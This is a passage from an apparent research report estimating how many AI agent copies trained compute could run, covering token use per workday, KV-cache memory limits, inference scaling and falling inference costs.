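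So a day of work that models could already do in 2025 probably takes fewer tokens in 2026, but a day of the hardest work they can now do may take many more than 8 million. None of the 2026 figures comes from repeating the 2025 comparison on the same METR tasks, so they don't show which change has affected the average more.

### Variation between tasks

Human time is also a poor guide to how many tokens a particular task will need. Experts had sorted the SWE-bench problems by how long they would take a professional developer. Bai and colleagues found that problems with longer human times tended to use more tokens, but the rank correlation was only 0.32, where 1 means the two orders match perfectly. About 7 per cent of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

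Token use also varies widely between attempts at the same problem. Of four runs, the one that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Success rates rose slightly from the run with the fewest tokens to the next, then levelled off. In the runs that used more tokens, agents often reopened and edited the same files repeatedly.

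Some of the difference comes from the models themselves. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and the models ranked much the same by token use on the 230 problems that all eight solved. A forecaster who took the exchange rate from Kimi K2 would estimate far fewer workers than one who took it from GPT-5, even with identical token ratios.

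This variation matters less for a large workforce than for any single job, because high and low token counts partly average out over millions of tasks. The average would still be too low if the test tasks used fewer tokens than the rest of the work.

### Tasks the model cannot finish

The method can only count tasks that the model completes. If a model solves a one-hour task with 500,000 tokens, its exchange rate for that task is 500,000 tokens per hour, but if it uses 5 million tokens and fails, the task has no exchange rate. METR makes the same point about the cost of reaching a fixed score, which is finite only if the model can reach that score.

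Occasional failure is easier to handle. METR describes a measure that divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. The same calculation works for tokens. If an attempt uses 500,000 tokens and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the average is 625,000 tokens per success. At a 10 per cent success rate, the average is 5 million, and it grows without limit as the chance of success approaches zero. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and someone also has to recognise which attempt worked.

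Leaving out failures makes a model look more productive than it is. On 100 of the 500 SWE-bench problems, all eight models failed. Bai and colleagues found that the models generally used more tokens on these than on the problems they all solved. The increase was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi K2. The models seem unable to reliably detect when they can't solve a problem, so they keep working on it.

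The formula can be misleading because it doesn't account for whether a model can do the work. At 0.8 to 8 million tokens per workday, GPT-3's training compute would be enough to run it for 470 to 4,700 work-years of programming, even though GPT-3 couldn't do hour-long programming tasks at all. An agent can replace a worker only on tasks it can finish, so the same caution applies to Epoch AI's suggestion in October 2026 that planned computing capacity could support more agents than the US has workers.

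Models that score well on tests can still fall short on real work. *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its general index of AI capabilities.

There may be no single exchange rate between human and agent work, even on tasks where a model makes some progress. METR compares curves showing how good a result people and agents get for a given amount of money. One rate works for every result only if the agent's curve is the human curve stretched or compressed by a constant factor. For example, an agent that needs a tenth of the money for a mediocre result would also need a tenth of the money for an excellent one. METR's researchers think that on most current tasks, agents' results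 improve quickly with spending and then level off, while people's keep improving.

The expenditure horizon is METR's term for the budget at which the person catches up with the model. Below that budget, progress costs less with tokens than with human labor. Above it, a forecaster who keeps using the exchange rate from small tasks will credit the model with work that a person would do for less. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first results as underwhelming. They came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and newer models might do better.

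A model that could do all human work would have no such missing tasks. But forecasting its token use would require knowing how many tokens it uses on work that today's models fail at, and we can't measure that with today's models. If Ord's pattern holds, the hardest of those tasks will be most expensive when a model first manages them, which is also when its training cluster becomes free. A forecast for that moment should therefore allow for more tokens per workday than GPT-5 needed on tasks well within its ability.

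## How many copies can the hardware run at once?

A cluster of 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips has enough memory to run about 1.1 million copies of Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, if each copy works with six pages of text. If each copy works with as much text as a novel, the cluster has room for only about 33,000. The copy formula used so far gives the same number in both cases because it includes only arithmetic, not memory.

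### The count of 1.2 million

The April 2024 forum post that forecast an "extreme compute overhang" used Llama 3 70B as its example. Meta trained this 70-billion-parameter model on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s. Under the post's assumptions, one H100 generates about 2,000 tokens per second in total and each copy needs 40, so each chip can run 50 copies and the whole cluster can run 1.2 million. If each copy needs only 30 tokens per second, the cluster can run 1.6 million.

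Generating 2,000 tokens per second takes 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about 28 per cent of an H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision. Meta used about 35 per cent of peak speed when training Llama 3.1 405B, so the calculation assumes that chips generate text almost as efficiently as they train.

A commenter objected that the hardware would run out of memory before it ran out of computing power. All copies on a server can share the same parameters, but each also needs its own working memory for the text in its context. The commenter imagined a model with 100 trillion parameters, where each copy's working memory was only 1 per cent of the size of the parameters. A million copies would then need around 10 million chips.

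Another reader replied that generating a token costs only 3 to 10 times as much as reading one, citing the fact that OpenAI charged three times as much for output as for input, and Anthropic five times. The commenter answered that these prices average over many kinds of request, most of which need little working memory. Following a server as it generates a single token helps show who was right.

### Memory bandwidth and batching

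A chip must fetch a parameter from memory before it can multiply by it. AI chips keep parameters in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory next to the processor. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM and can read 3.35 terabytes per second from it, a rate called the memory bandwidth. Llama 3 70B's parameters take up about 140 GB at 16-bit precision, too much for one chip, so a developer would typically spread them over a server with eight H100s. Together, they have 640 GB of memory and can read about 27 terabytes per second.

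This server takes about 5 milliseconds to read all the parameters once, but only about 0.02 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. Running a single copy, it can generate at most about 190 tokens per second, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

Batching makes use of that idle time. The server fetches each parameter once and uses it to calculate the next token for many copies before fetching another. Running two copies takes barely longer than running one. At about 300 copies, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters, and adding more copies slows all of them down. Epoch AI uses the same reasoning in its model of a compute shortage, where each step takes the longer of the arithmetic time and the memory time because a chip can do both at once.

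Training doesn't depend on having many copies in this way, because the training text already exists and a chip can fetch a parameter once and apply it to thousands of tokens of the same passage. The same is true when a model reads its instructions. But when a model writes, it must finish each token before starting the next, so the tokens in a batch have to come from different copies, each with its own context in memory.

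### The KV cache

The server stores two lists of numbers for every token at every layer, so that attention can compare each new token with earlier ones without reprocessing them. The model uses the first list, the key, to make the comparison, and takes information from the second, the value, if the token is relevant. The stored keys and values make up the KV cache.

Meta has published Llama 3 70B's architecture, so anyone can calculate the size of its cache. The model has 80 layers, each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, and each key or value contains 128 numbers of 2 bytes:

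2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

That is about 0.33 MB per token, compared with about four bytes for the same token as plain text. After loading the parameters, each server has about 500 GB left for its copies' caches. The last column of the table multiplies the number of copies that fit on one server by the cluster's 3,000 servers.

| Context per copy (tokens) | Cache per copy | Copies per server | Copies on 24,000 chips |
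|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.3 GB | 370 | 1.1 million |
| 8,192 | 2.7 GB | 185 | 560,000 |
| 32,000 | 10.5 GB | 47 | 140,000 |
| 128,000 | 42 GB | 11 | 33,000 |

The original Llama 3 70B accepted at most 8,192 tokens. The lower rows apply to Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same architecture but accepts up to 128,000.

The counts are slightly too high because the software also needs some memory. But they assume every copy's context is full. If a copy's context grows steadily from nothing to 128,000 tokens, it averages half that, so a server that allocates memory only as copies need it could run about twice as many.

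### Who was right?

When a server's memory is full, the server has to read nearly all of it at every step, including the parameters once and every copy's cache. Reading 640 GB takes about 24 milliseconds, so each copy generates about 42 tokens per second regardless of context length. With 370 copies, the server generates about 15,500 tokens per second, or 1,900 per chip. This is almost exactly what the forum post assumed, so 1.2 million is a reasonable estimate of the number of copies that can run with short contexts.

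With 11 copies, output falls to about 58 tokens per second per chip, and the server uses less than 2 per cent of its arithmetic capacity. The commenter's objection is right for copies with long contexts.

At 50 per cent utilisation, an H100 can read about 3,500 tokens per second. Generating a token then costs 3 to 10 times as much as reading one when contexts are roughly 7,000 to 23,000 tokens long, and over 30 times as much at 128,000 tokens, even though reading also slows down at that length. Prices from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to the cost of running a workforce of agents whose contexts are much longer than the average chatbot user's.

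Agents tend to have long contexts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a hardware test based on recorded coding sessions, includes contexts that grow beyond 100,000 tokens. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, more than 85 per cent of agents' tokens come from cached prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Cached tokens take less compute to process, but they still occupy memory.

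A server can run out of memory before it reaches its bandwidth limit. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes chips that fall well short of both their arithmetic and bandwidth limits because their memory is full. This could happen, for example, when many agents are waiting for a test program to finish, because the server keeps their caches in memory but doesn't read them.

### Smaller caches

Llama 3 70B already has a fairly small cache for its size because it uses grouped-query attention. Each layer makes 64 separate comparisons, and each group of eight shares one set of keys and values. In the original transformer design, each comparison would have its own set, so the cache would take up 2.6 MB per token and the server could hold only 46 copies at 4,096 tokens.

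DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values into one shorter list and reconstructs what it needs from that list. The list has 576 numbers in each of the model's 61 layers, which take up about 70 KB per token at 16-bit precision. Llama 3 70B's cache is about five times as large per token, although DeepSeek-V3 has nearly ten times as many parameters.

Limiting attention to a short window, as most of MiMo-V2-Flash's layers do, also saves memory. Those layers can discard anything older than the window, so for long contexts the cache is nearly six times smaller than if every layer kept the full context. Selective attention, as in GLM-5, is less useful for saving memory. It reduces how much a chip reads and calculates for each token, but the whole context has to stay in memory because the model may select any part of it.

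The cache also grows more slowly than the model. Llama 3.1 405B has almost six times as many parameters as the 70B model but needs only 1.6 times as much cache per token, because it has 126 layers instead of 80 and stores the same amount per layer. The commenter's example of a 100-trillion-parameter model therefore looks pessimistic. One per cent of that model's parameters would take up about a terabyte at 8-bit precision, enough for two million tokens of context at Llama 3.1 405B's rate.

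Developers can also save memory without changing the model's design. Storing the cache at 8-bit precision halves its size. If thousands of copies begin with the same instructions, a server can store the cache for that part once. It can also move the caches of waiting copies to ordinary memory, which is slower and cheaper than HBM.

Adding memory to chips can increase the space for caches by a larger percentage than it increases total memory, because the parameters take up the same amount as before. Nvidia's B300 has 50 per cent more HBM than the older B200. In a test with 384 agents running at once, reported in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, the B300s held 43 million tokens of cache, or about 112,000 per agent, and the B200s held 22 million, or about 57,000. The B300s also cost more, and SemiAnalysis found that the two gave quite similar performance for the money.

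### How many agents does a chip support in practice?

AA-AgentPerf replays coding sessions on real hardware and counts how many a system can keep running at a required speed. Nvidia's first results, reported by Wccftech, are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A GB300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, supported 57.5 agents, while an H200 from the previous generation supported 1.4.

Memory explains much of this gap. At 4 bits each, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up 800 GB. A server with eight H200s has about 1,130 GB of memory, so the parameters fill most of it. GB300s come in racks of 72 with more than 20,000 GB in total, and a single set of parameters spread across a rack takes up only 4 per cent of that. The result also reflects how much caches have shrunk. A GB300 has 288 GB, or 5 GB for each of the 57.5 agents, which would hold only about 15,000 tokens of Llama 3 70B's cache.

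These results lower the earlier estimate for a 90-day training run of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was 255,000 copies at 50 tokens per second. At 8-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation, that run would have needed about 620 GB300s or 1,560 H200s. At the measured rates, the GB300s could run about 36,000 agents, about a seventh of the earlier estimate, and the H200s could run about 2,200, less than a hundredth of it.

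The difference between the chips may be smaller than Nvidia's results suggest, since Nvidia had good reason to tune the software for its newest product. An Epoch AI index estimates how many agent requests each type of chip can handle at once, and it gives a GB300 only 8 times the capacity of an H200. Each request in the index's model starts with 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report. When Epoch AI checked the index against measurements of Kimi K3, GB300s achieved about half the predicted throughput.

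Even so, new chips seem to be easing the memory limit. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their peak speed at 8-bit precision grew only 2.6-fold. A forecaster who scaled up the number of agents by peak speed alone would have underestimated capacity in 2026 by almost half. The gain from the GB300's generation was unusually large, though, and Epoch AI expects the next generation to raise capacity per chip about 2.2-fold.

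### Many slow copies or fewer fast ones?

An operator can make each copy faster by putting fewer of them in a batch. The server then has fewer caches to read at each step, but it still has to read all the parameters, so total output falls. For the eight-chip server running Llama 3 70B with 4,096 tokens of context per copy, memory bandwidth sets these upper limits:

| Copies on the server | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
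|---|---|---|
| 370 | 42 | 15,500 |
| 100 | 97 | 9,700 |
| 10 | 170 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 190 | 190 |

Going from 370 copies to 10 makes each one about four times as fast but reduces total output by almost nine tenths. With Steinhardt's method of dividing the work among many more chips, each copy running four times as fast would replace only eight ordinary copies, before overheads.

Measurements on newer hardware follow the same pattern. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, a GB300 system serves about 1,106 simultaneous users at the cheapest of three settings and about 381 at the most expensive, where each token costs nearly three times as much.

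The best-known forecast of fast copies comes from AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 the leading company could use only 6 per cent of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second each. The forecast calculates the number of copies from memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic throughput, which is the right choice for copies that spend most of their time writing.

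That speed is about 670 tokens per second, more than three times the highest speed in the table, and the model would probably be much larger than Llama 3 70B. This speed would be hard to reach on ordinary training chips, and in the forecast most of the copies run on chips specialised for inference. The result therefore depends on the company buying inference chips in addition to the chips it used for training.

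A million copies at 50 times human speed do as much thinking as 50 million copies at human speed. The forecast puts human thought at 600 words per minute. At the 380 words per minute that Steinhardt used, the million copies would match 79 million people thinking around the clock.

Running fewer, faster copies also saves memory. If each copy's cache takes up 10 GB, a million copies need 10 million GB, the HBM of about 35,000 GB300s. Fifty million slower copies would need the HBM of 1.7 million GB300s for their caches alone. Where memory is scarce and bandwidth is plentiful, fast copies may do the same work more cheaply.

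### Epoch AI's count of future agents

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, published in October 2026, estimates how many agents could run at the same time on all the AI chips that manufacturers could build with the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) shipped from 2025 through 2027. The estimate is 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models. This covers the whole world's supply, so it is far larger than the number of copies any one training cluster could run.

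*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's method for estimating how many agents AI chips could run. The estimate starts from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because a shortage of it limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 per cent of the world's HBM supply by value. Li and Bye converted projected HBM shipments into an equivalent number of GB300 chips, then multiplied by how many agents each chip could run. They count one continuously running session of a model as an agent.

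This gives about 1.9 billion agents for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If Epoch AI used Nvidia's figure of 57.5 agents per chip, the projected memory would be enough for about 33 million GB300s, and the estimate for frontier models would be between one and five agents per chip.

Such low numbers are plausible for very large models. Nesov puts the largest models of 2026 at 1.3 trillion active parameters. If arithmetic were the only limit, a GB300 at 40 per cent utilisation could run about 15 copies of a model that size at 50 tokens per second each. Memory limits would reduce that number. But the companies don't publish how many agents they run on each chip, so Epoch AI also relied on the cost of an hour of an agent's work. Costs are a less direct guide than a benchmark, which may partly explain why the range is so wide.

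Li and Bye calculate that the frontier agents, working nights and weekends, would put in as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The comparison covers only hours and doesn't adjust for how quickly the agents work, how good the results are, or whether they can do the jobs at all.

The estimate also assumes that the chips are running, but Li and Bye note that delays in building data centres could keep some of them out of use. Demand is another limit. If a fifth of the compute served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, compared with roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if their revenue keeps growing fivefold annually. But prices are unlikely to stay at current levels. Epoch AI has found that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls by about 47 per cent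 each quarter, so the same number of agents could earn much less.

A developer that trained a frontier model on 100,000 GB300s could run between 100,000 and about 500,000 agents on the same cluster, at one to five agents per chip. The same chips could run almost 6 million agents based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

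## Does longer reasoning at run time reduce the number of copies?

If the first model to match human experts needs 100 times as many tokens per task as a forecaster assumed, the chips that trained it will do only a hundredth of the work the forecaster predicted. This became a serious possibility in late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Reasoning at length is one form of inference scaling, which means improving a model's answers by using more compute on each task at run time. A model can also write many answers and keep the best one, or search through possible next steps before choosing.

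A forecaster can count longer reasoning as fewer copies or as the same number of copies working more slowly. Longer reasoning also fills more of the KV cache, so fewer copies fit in memory, but the larger effect is usually that a day's work takes more tokens.

### One per cent as many tasks

Toby Ord made this argument in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, after press reports that training models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains. In his example, if developers instead increased inference per task 100-fold, they could initially use a new model for 1 per cent as many tasks as if the same ability had come from pre-training.

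Each tenfold increase in inference compute may also make a system up to ten times as expensive to run. If earlier trends had continued, the first human-level AI would have cost much less than human labour, so its owner could have spent the profits on more chips and run more copies. With enough inference scaling, it could instead cost more than the people it might replace. Researchers could then study it and governments could observe it before it had much effect on the economy.

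Ord uses a rule of thumb that ten times the inference compute is worth about five times the pre-training compute, so a hundredfold increase in inference is worth about 25 times the pre-training. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a revised version for the research organisation GovAI, Ord (2025) estimates that each tenfold increase in inference is worth 3 to 10 times the pre-training. He adds that the gains often level off after a few such increases.

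The 1 per cent figure doesn't account for the size of the alternative model. Under compute-optimal training, a model with 25 times the pre-training compute has about five times as many parameters, so it uses about five times the compute per token. It also needs a cluster 25 times as fast to finish training in the same time. The table sets the original model's values to 1.

| Model | Training compute | Compute per task | Tasks on the same chips | Tasks on its own training cluster |
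|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Original model with 100 times the inference | 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Larger model of equal ability | 25 | 5 | 0.2 | 5 |

On the same chips, the model that reasons for longer completes a twentieth as many tasks as the larger model. If each developer has only the cluster it trained on, the difference grows to 500-fold. The right comparison depends on whether the developer would have bought the extra chips anyway.

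Few developers would scale up inference equally for every task. Ord expects scaling to help most with tasks whose answers are easy to check and tasks that take people a long time. A user might spend 1,000 times the usual compute on a hard mathematics problem and the usual amount on everything else. If one task in a hundred used 1,000 times the compute, average compute per task would rise to about 11 times the usual amount, and the cluster would do about a tenth as many tasks.

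### A few experts or many assistants

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated the size of the effect in a LessWrong post, *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. Earlier estimates, including Karnofsky's, implied tens or hundreds of millions of human equivalents when AI first outperforms top experts. Greenblatt supposes that AI reaches this point in about three years and at first costs ten times as much as the experts.

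OpenAI was then spending about $5 billion a year on compute, or $570,000 an hour. If spending tripled every year, it would reach about $15 million an hour after three years. In this example, an expert costs $300 an hour and the AI costs ten times as much, or $3,000, for the same work, so the budget would pay for the work of 5,000 experts at any moment. The AI can work about four times as many hours as a person, so this equals the work of about 20,000 people.

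Greenblatt expects that number to rise quickly. GPT-4o mini was about as capable as GPT-4 and roughly 100 times cheaper, and their training runs were about a year and a half apart, so the cost of that capability fell about 20-fold a year. If costs fell 50-fold in a year, the 20,000 would become a million. By then, the developer could spend ten times as much on a few tasks and get results that no expert could match. Greenblatt thinks this combination of a little superhuman labour and abundant expert-level labour could bring additional risks.

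The developer would also have to choose between quality and quantity. One commenter imagined an AI that could work at its highest level of ability for ten times human cost, or at a weaker but still useful level for a hundredth of human cost. On Greenblatt's budget, the developer could run either 20,000 experts or 20 million weaker workers. He notes that using less inference per task and completing more tasks might be better, in which case few or no copies would work at expert level even after that became possible.

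He later guessed that the scarcity would last three months or less, much shorter than the year in his own example. That guess depends on AI speeding up AI research, which he expects. Compute at run time might substitute for training very well or hardly at all, and he thinks it would be a mistake to plan for only one of these possibilities.

### How much training can inference replace?

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for Epoch AI, studied several ways of exchanging one kind of compute for the other while keeping performance the same. Their estimates vary with the type of task:

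| Type of task | Increase in compute per task | Training compute falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 |
| Tasks that involve a sequence of steps or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 |

The first row excludes tasks that depend on specific facts or very particular skills, because reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. The last row covers only programming problems and formal mathematics, where software can test each answer, so a weak model can write a huge number of attempts and submit one that passes. When answers are hard to check, repeated attempts reduce training compute by at most a factor of 10, and that reduction takes about 28 times as much inference compute.

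Villalobos and Atkinson also tested programs that play the board game Hex by searching through possible moves before choosing one. More search made up for less training. Weak players needed about 40 times as much search to make up for a tenfold cut in training, while strong players needed 13 times as much search to make up for a roughly 40-fold cut. At perfect play, neither could replace the other, because a program needed a certain amount of both.

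Combining methods rarely reduces training compute by more than a factor of 100 to 1,000, because two methods often improve a model in the same way. When a model will be used heavily, developers have reason to use more compute in training so that it needs less at inference, for example by training a smaller model on more text. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore expected companies to offer the public models that use little inference compute, while more capable versions stayed too expensive for wide use. Their prediction, published before reasoning models existed, is similar to Greenblatt's picture of scarce and abundant labour.

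### Evidence from reasoning models

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) provides more recent data. It was written during a fellowship with the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but its conclusions are not necessarily MIRI's. It groups public test results by the models' training compute and the number of tokens they used, then averages the ten best scores in each group.

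Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the test, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two counts differ by a factor of 14.

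Each token also takes less compute in a smaller model. If both groups were compute-optimal, the smaller models would have about a third as many parameters, so 14 times the tokens would take only about 4.5 times the compute. That is a better trade-off than Villalobos and Atkinson estimated for most language tasks. The 4.5 figure may still overstate the extra inference needed, because models with more training compute tend to be newer and to benefit from better methods.

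This exchange reduces the overhang in two ways. By the square-root rule, a training run a tenth the size has a token ratio about a third as large, and the smaller model also needs 14 times as many tokens per task. Given as much compute as was used to train it, the smaller model could therefore answer about a forty-fifth as many questions as the larger model could with its own training compute.

Two models that OpenAI released on the same day give a cleaner comparison. OpenAI used nine times as much compute to train gpt-oss-120b as gpt-oss-20b, and the larger model scored higher on every test at any token budget. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of agents that use tools and talk to customers. The larger model's advantage was generally greater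 on harder tests, so for tasks that today's models can't do, long reasoning may be a poor substitute for training.

In every half-year that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped improving after some number of tokens, though newer models could usually make use of more. The data don't cover repeated attempts with checking, the method that allows the largest trades between training compute and run-time compute. For most work where that method isn't used, these results suggest that the first human-level model is more likely to combine a very large training run with long reasoning than to be a small model that makes up the whole difference at run time.

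### How should a developer divide its compute?

According to Epoch AI, a developer that can trade training compute for inference compute should use similar amounts of each. Suppose it uses 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 FLOP) to train a model and 100 zettaFLOP to run it over its lifetime. If ten times the training compute allows a tenfold cut in inference compute, the developer can get the same results with 10 zettaFLOP for each, which reduces the total from 101 to 20 zettaFLOP.

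The shares are unequal when the exchange isn't one for one. Suppose β orders of magnitude more training compute replaces α orders of magnitude of inference compute, and let T and I be the total compute used for training and inference. A small step towards more training raises T in proportion to βT and lowers I in proportion to αI. Total compute is lowest when these changes cancel out, so βT = αI, and training gets α/(α + β) of the total.

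If tenfold more training compute cuts inference compute a hundredfold, a developer should use two thirds of its total compute for training. With 300 zettaFLOP, that means 200 for training and 100 for inference. A developer using 150 for each could get the same results with a total of about 283 by shifting the split slightly towards training. Under Ord's rule of thumb, training would get 59 per cent. The best split would be as uneven as ten to one only if the exchange rate between training and inference compute were very lopsided.

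This result implies, though Epoch AI doesn't say so, that the overhang depends on how many tasks the developer expects the model to do. Lifetime inference compute is the number of tasks multiplied by the compute per task. If it roughly equals the training compute, then the training compute divided by the compute per task is roughly the expected number of tasks. A developer expecting a billion tasks would train a model with about a billion times the compute needed for one task, while one expecting a million hard research tasks would use less compute for training and let the model reason for longer on each task. The overhang of a popular chatbot could therefore be a poor guide to that of a model built for a small amount of difficult work.

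OpenAI's spending in 2024 is compatible with Epoch AI's result, though the comparison is rough. By the earlier estimates, the company spent about a third as much on inference as on research and development, and nearly four times as much on inference as on final training runs.

Developers can't always reach the ideal split between training and inference spending. They have to guess demand in advance, and chips bought later will be cheaper, which favours spending on inference. They could also run out of known ways to save inference compute, leaving a popular model that costs much more to run than to train.

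### Train once, deploy many

The same exchange lies behind the economic argument at the start of the report, that twice the compute gives more than twice the output. Epoch AI illustrates it with four models, each labelled by how much compute goes into training and running it:

| Model | Training (FLOP) | Inference (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^26 | 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 1 |
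| B | 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 2 |
| C | 2 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 2 |
| D | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 4 |

Model B is model A run in twice as many copies, so it produces twice as much. Model C has the same inference compute as A, but its extra training makes each copy twice as productive. Model D has both the extra copies and the extra training, so it produces four times as much as A with twice the total compute.

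These numbers follow from the earlier formula, I × T^c, with c = 1. The formula requires only that twice as many copies do twice as much work, and that dividing training by any factor x leaves output unchanged if inference grows by x^c. With c = 0.5, model D would still produce 2.8 times as much as A.

Companies that employ people get something similar from research, because a new idea can make every worker more productive. But an AI developer can also make copies of an improved model. Epoch AI extends the argument to an economy in which AIs make the chips they run on, and finds that growth keeps accelerating as the additional chips train better models and run more copies.

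The formula becomes hard to believe when compute increases by a large factor. In the earlier table of compute-optimal models, 100 times the training compute gave a cluster that could run ten times as many copies. With c = 1, increasing both kinds of compute 100-fold would raise output 10,000-fold, so each copy of the larger model would have to do 1,000 times as much work as a copy of the smaller one. Epoch AI accepts that the exchange must eventually fail, because producing a token takes some minimum amount of compute and a model therefore can't become more efficient forever. Until then, returns can increase even if the exchange works only within a limited range of ratios between training and inference compute, because a developer can increase both together.

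For the first human-level model, this argument partly offsets Ord's. A larger cluster would run more copies, and the better model trained on it might need less reasoning for each task.

### How quickly does the cost fall?

Even if the first human-level work takes 100 times as much inference as expected, it may not stay that expensive. *The plunging price of thought*, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the cost would fall 100-fold in 1.8 years.

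Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report, describes how Emberson and Roodman find the cheapest model that can reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games at each date. They calculate cost from both the price per token and the number of tokens the model uses. In early 2025, answering about 81 per cent of GPQA Diamond questions correctly cost $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached that score for $0.0004 per question.

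The cost of a newly reached score falls faster. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* gives the average fall as 66 per cent a quarter at first and 32 per cent after two years. If the rate slowed steadily between those points, a hundredfold cost increase would disappear in about 1.4 years. But the cost would fall only about threefold in the first three months, so Greenblatt's guess of a three-month scarcity requires much faster progress.

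Other estimates range widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by researchers at MIT, finds that costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad set of tests, falls by a median factor of 73 a year. A weighted average of the same data gives a factor of about 32,000, or 27 without one performance level distorted by the high cost of o1.

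Part of each fall comes from cheaper hardware, which makes no difference to a cluster that already exists. The last column of the table removes this part by assuming, as Greenblatt does, that hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5 a year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in cost | Years to offset a hundredfold increase | Years without cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 5 to 10 times | 2.0 to 2.9 | 2.4 to 3.8 |
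| Epoch AI | 13 times | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Ruiloba Portilla | 73 times | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Even these longer times may be too short. Emberson and Roodman suggest, but didn't test, that a company with a new ability can charge extra until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall in price comes from lower profit, and that part doesn't let the same chips do more work. None of these estimates changes the number of copies that can run on the day training ends, because the savings come mostly from later models.

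### Does the fall extend to long tasks?

The five tests behind the 13-fold figure consist of separate problems whose answers software can check. Developers may train models specifically for such tests. Pplware reports the study's warning that good scores are not the same as useful work. An agent working on a project for days has to plan, notice its mistakes and keep track of what it has done. Small, cheap models may be much worse at this than at science questions.

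Epoch AI's article on how long high inference costs last estimates that they generally fall by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. Its hypothetical example is the first AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model, but only for $50,000. At the estimated rate, the price would fall to between $5,000 and $10,000 after one year and between $500 and $2,000 after two. The article supports this rate with a fall measured on mathematics problems.

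There is some evidence that long tasks have not been unusually expensive for AI agents. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, a LessWrong post, finds that agents' cost relative to a person's falls as the tasks they complete successfully get longer. It also finds that progress is just as fast when agents' spending is capped at a fixed fraction of what a person would cost. Both findings count against Ord's evidence, described earlier, that agents become much more expensive near the limit of their ability.

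But the post acknowledges a selection effect in the cost ratios. Models complete few long tasks, and these are probably the ones that happen to be cheap. The ratios are a fair basis for judging whether past progress was affordable, which is the post's question, but a poor one for estimating the cost of a workforce that has to complete the expensive tasks too.

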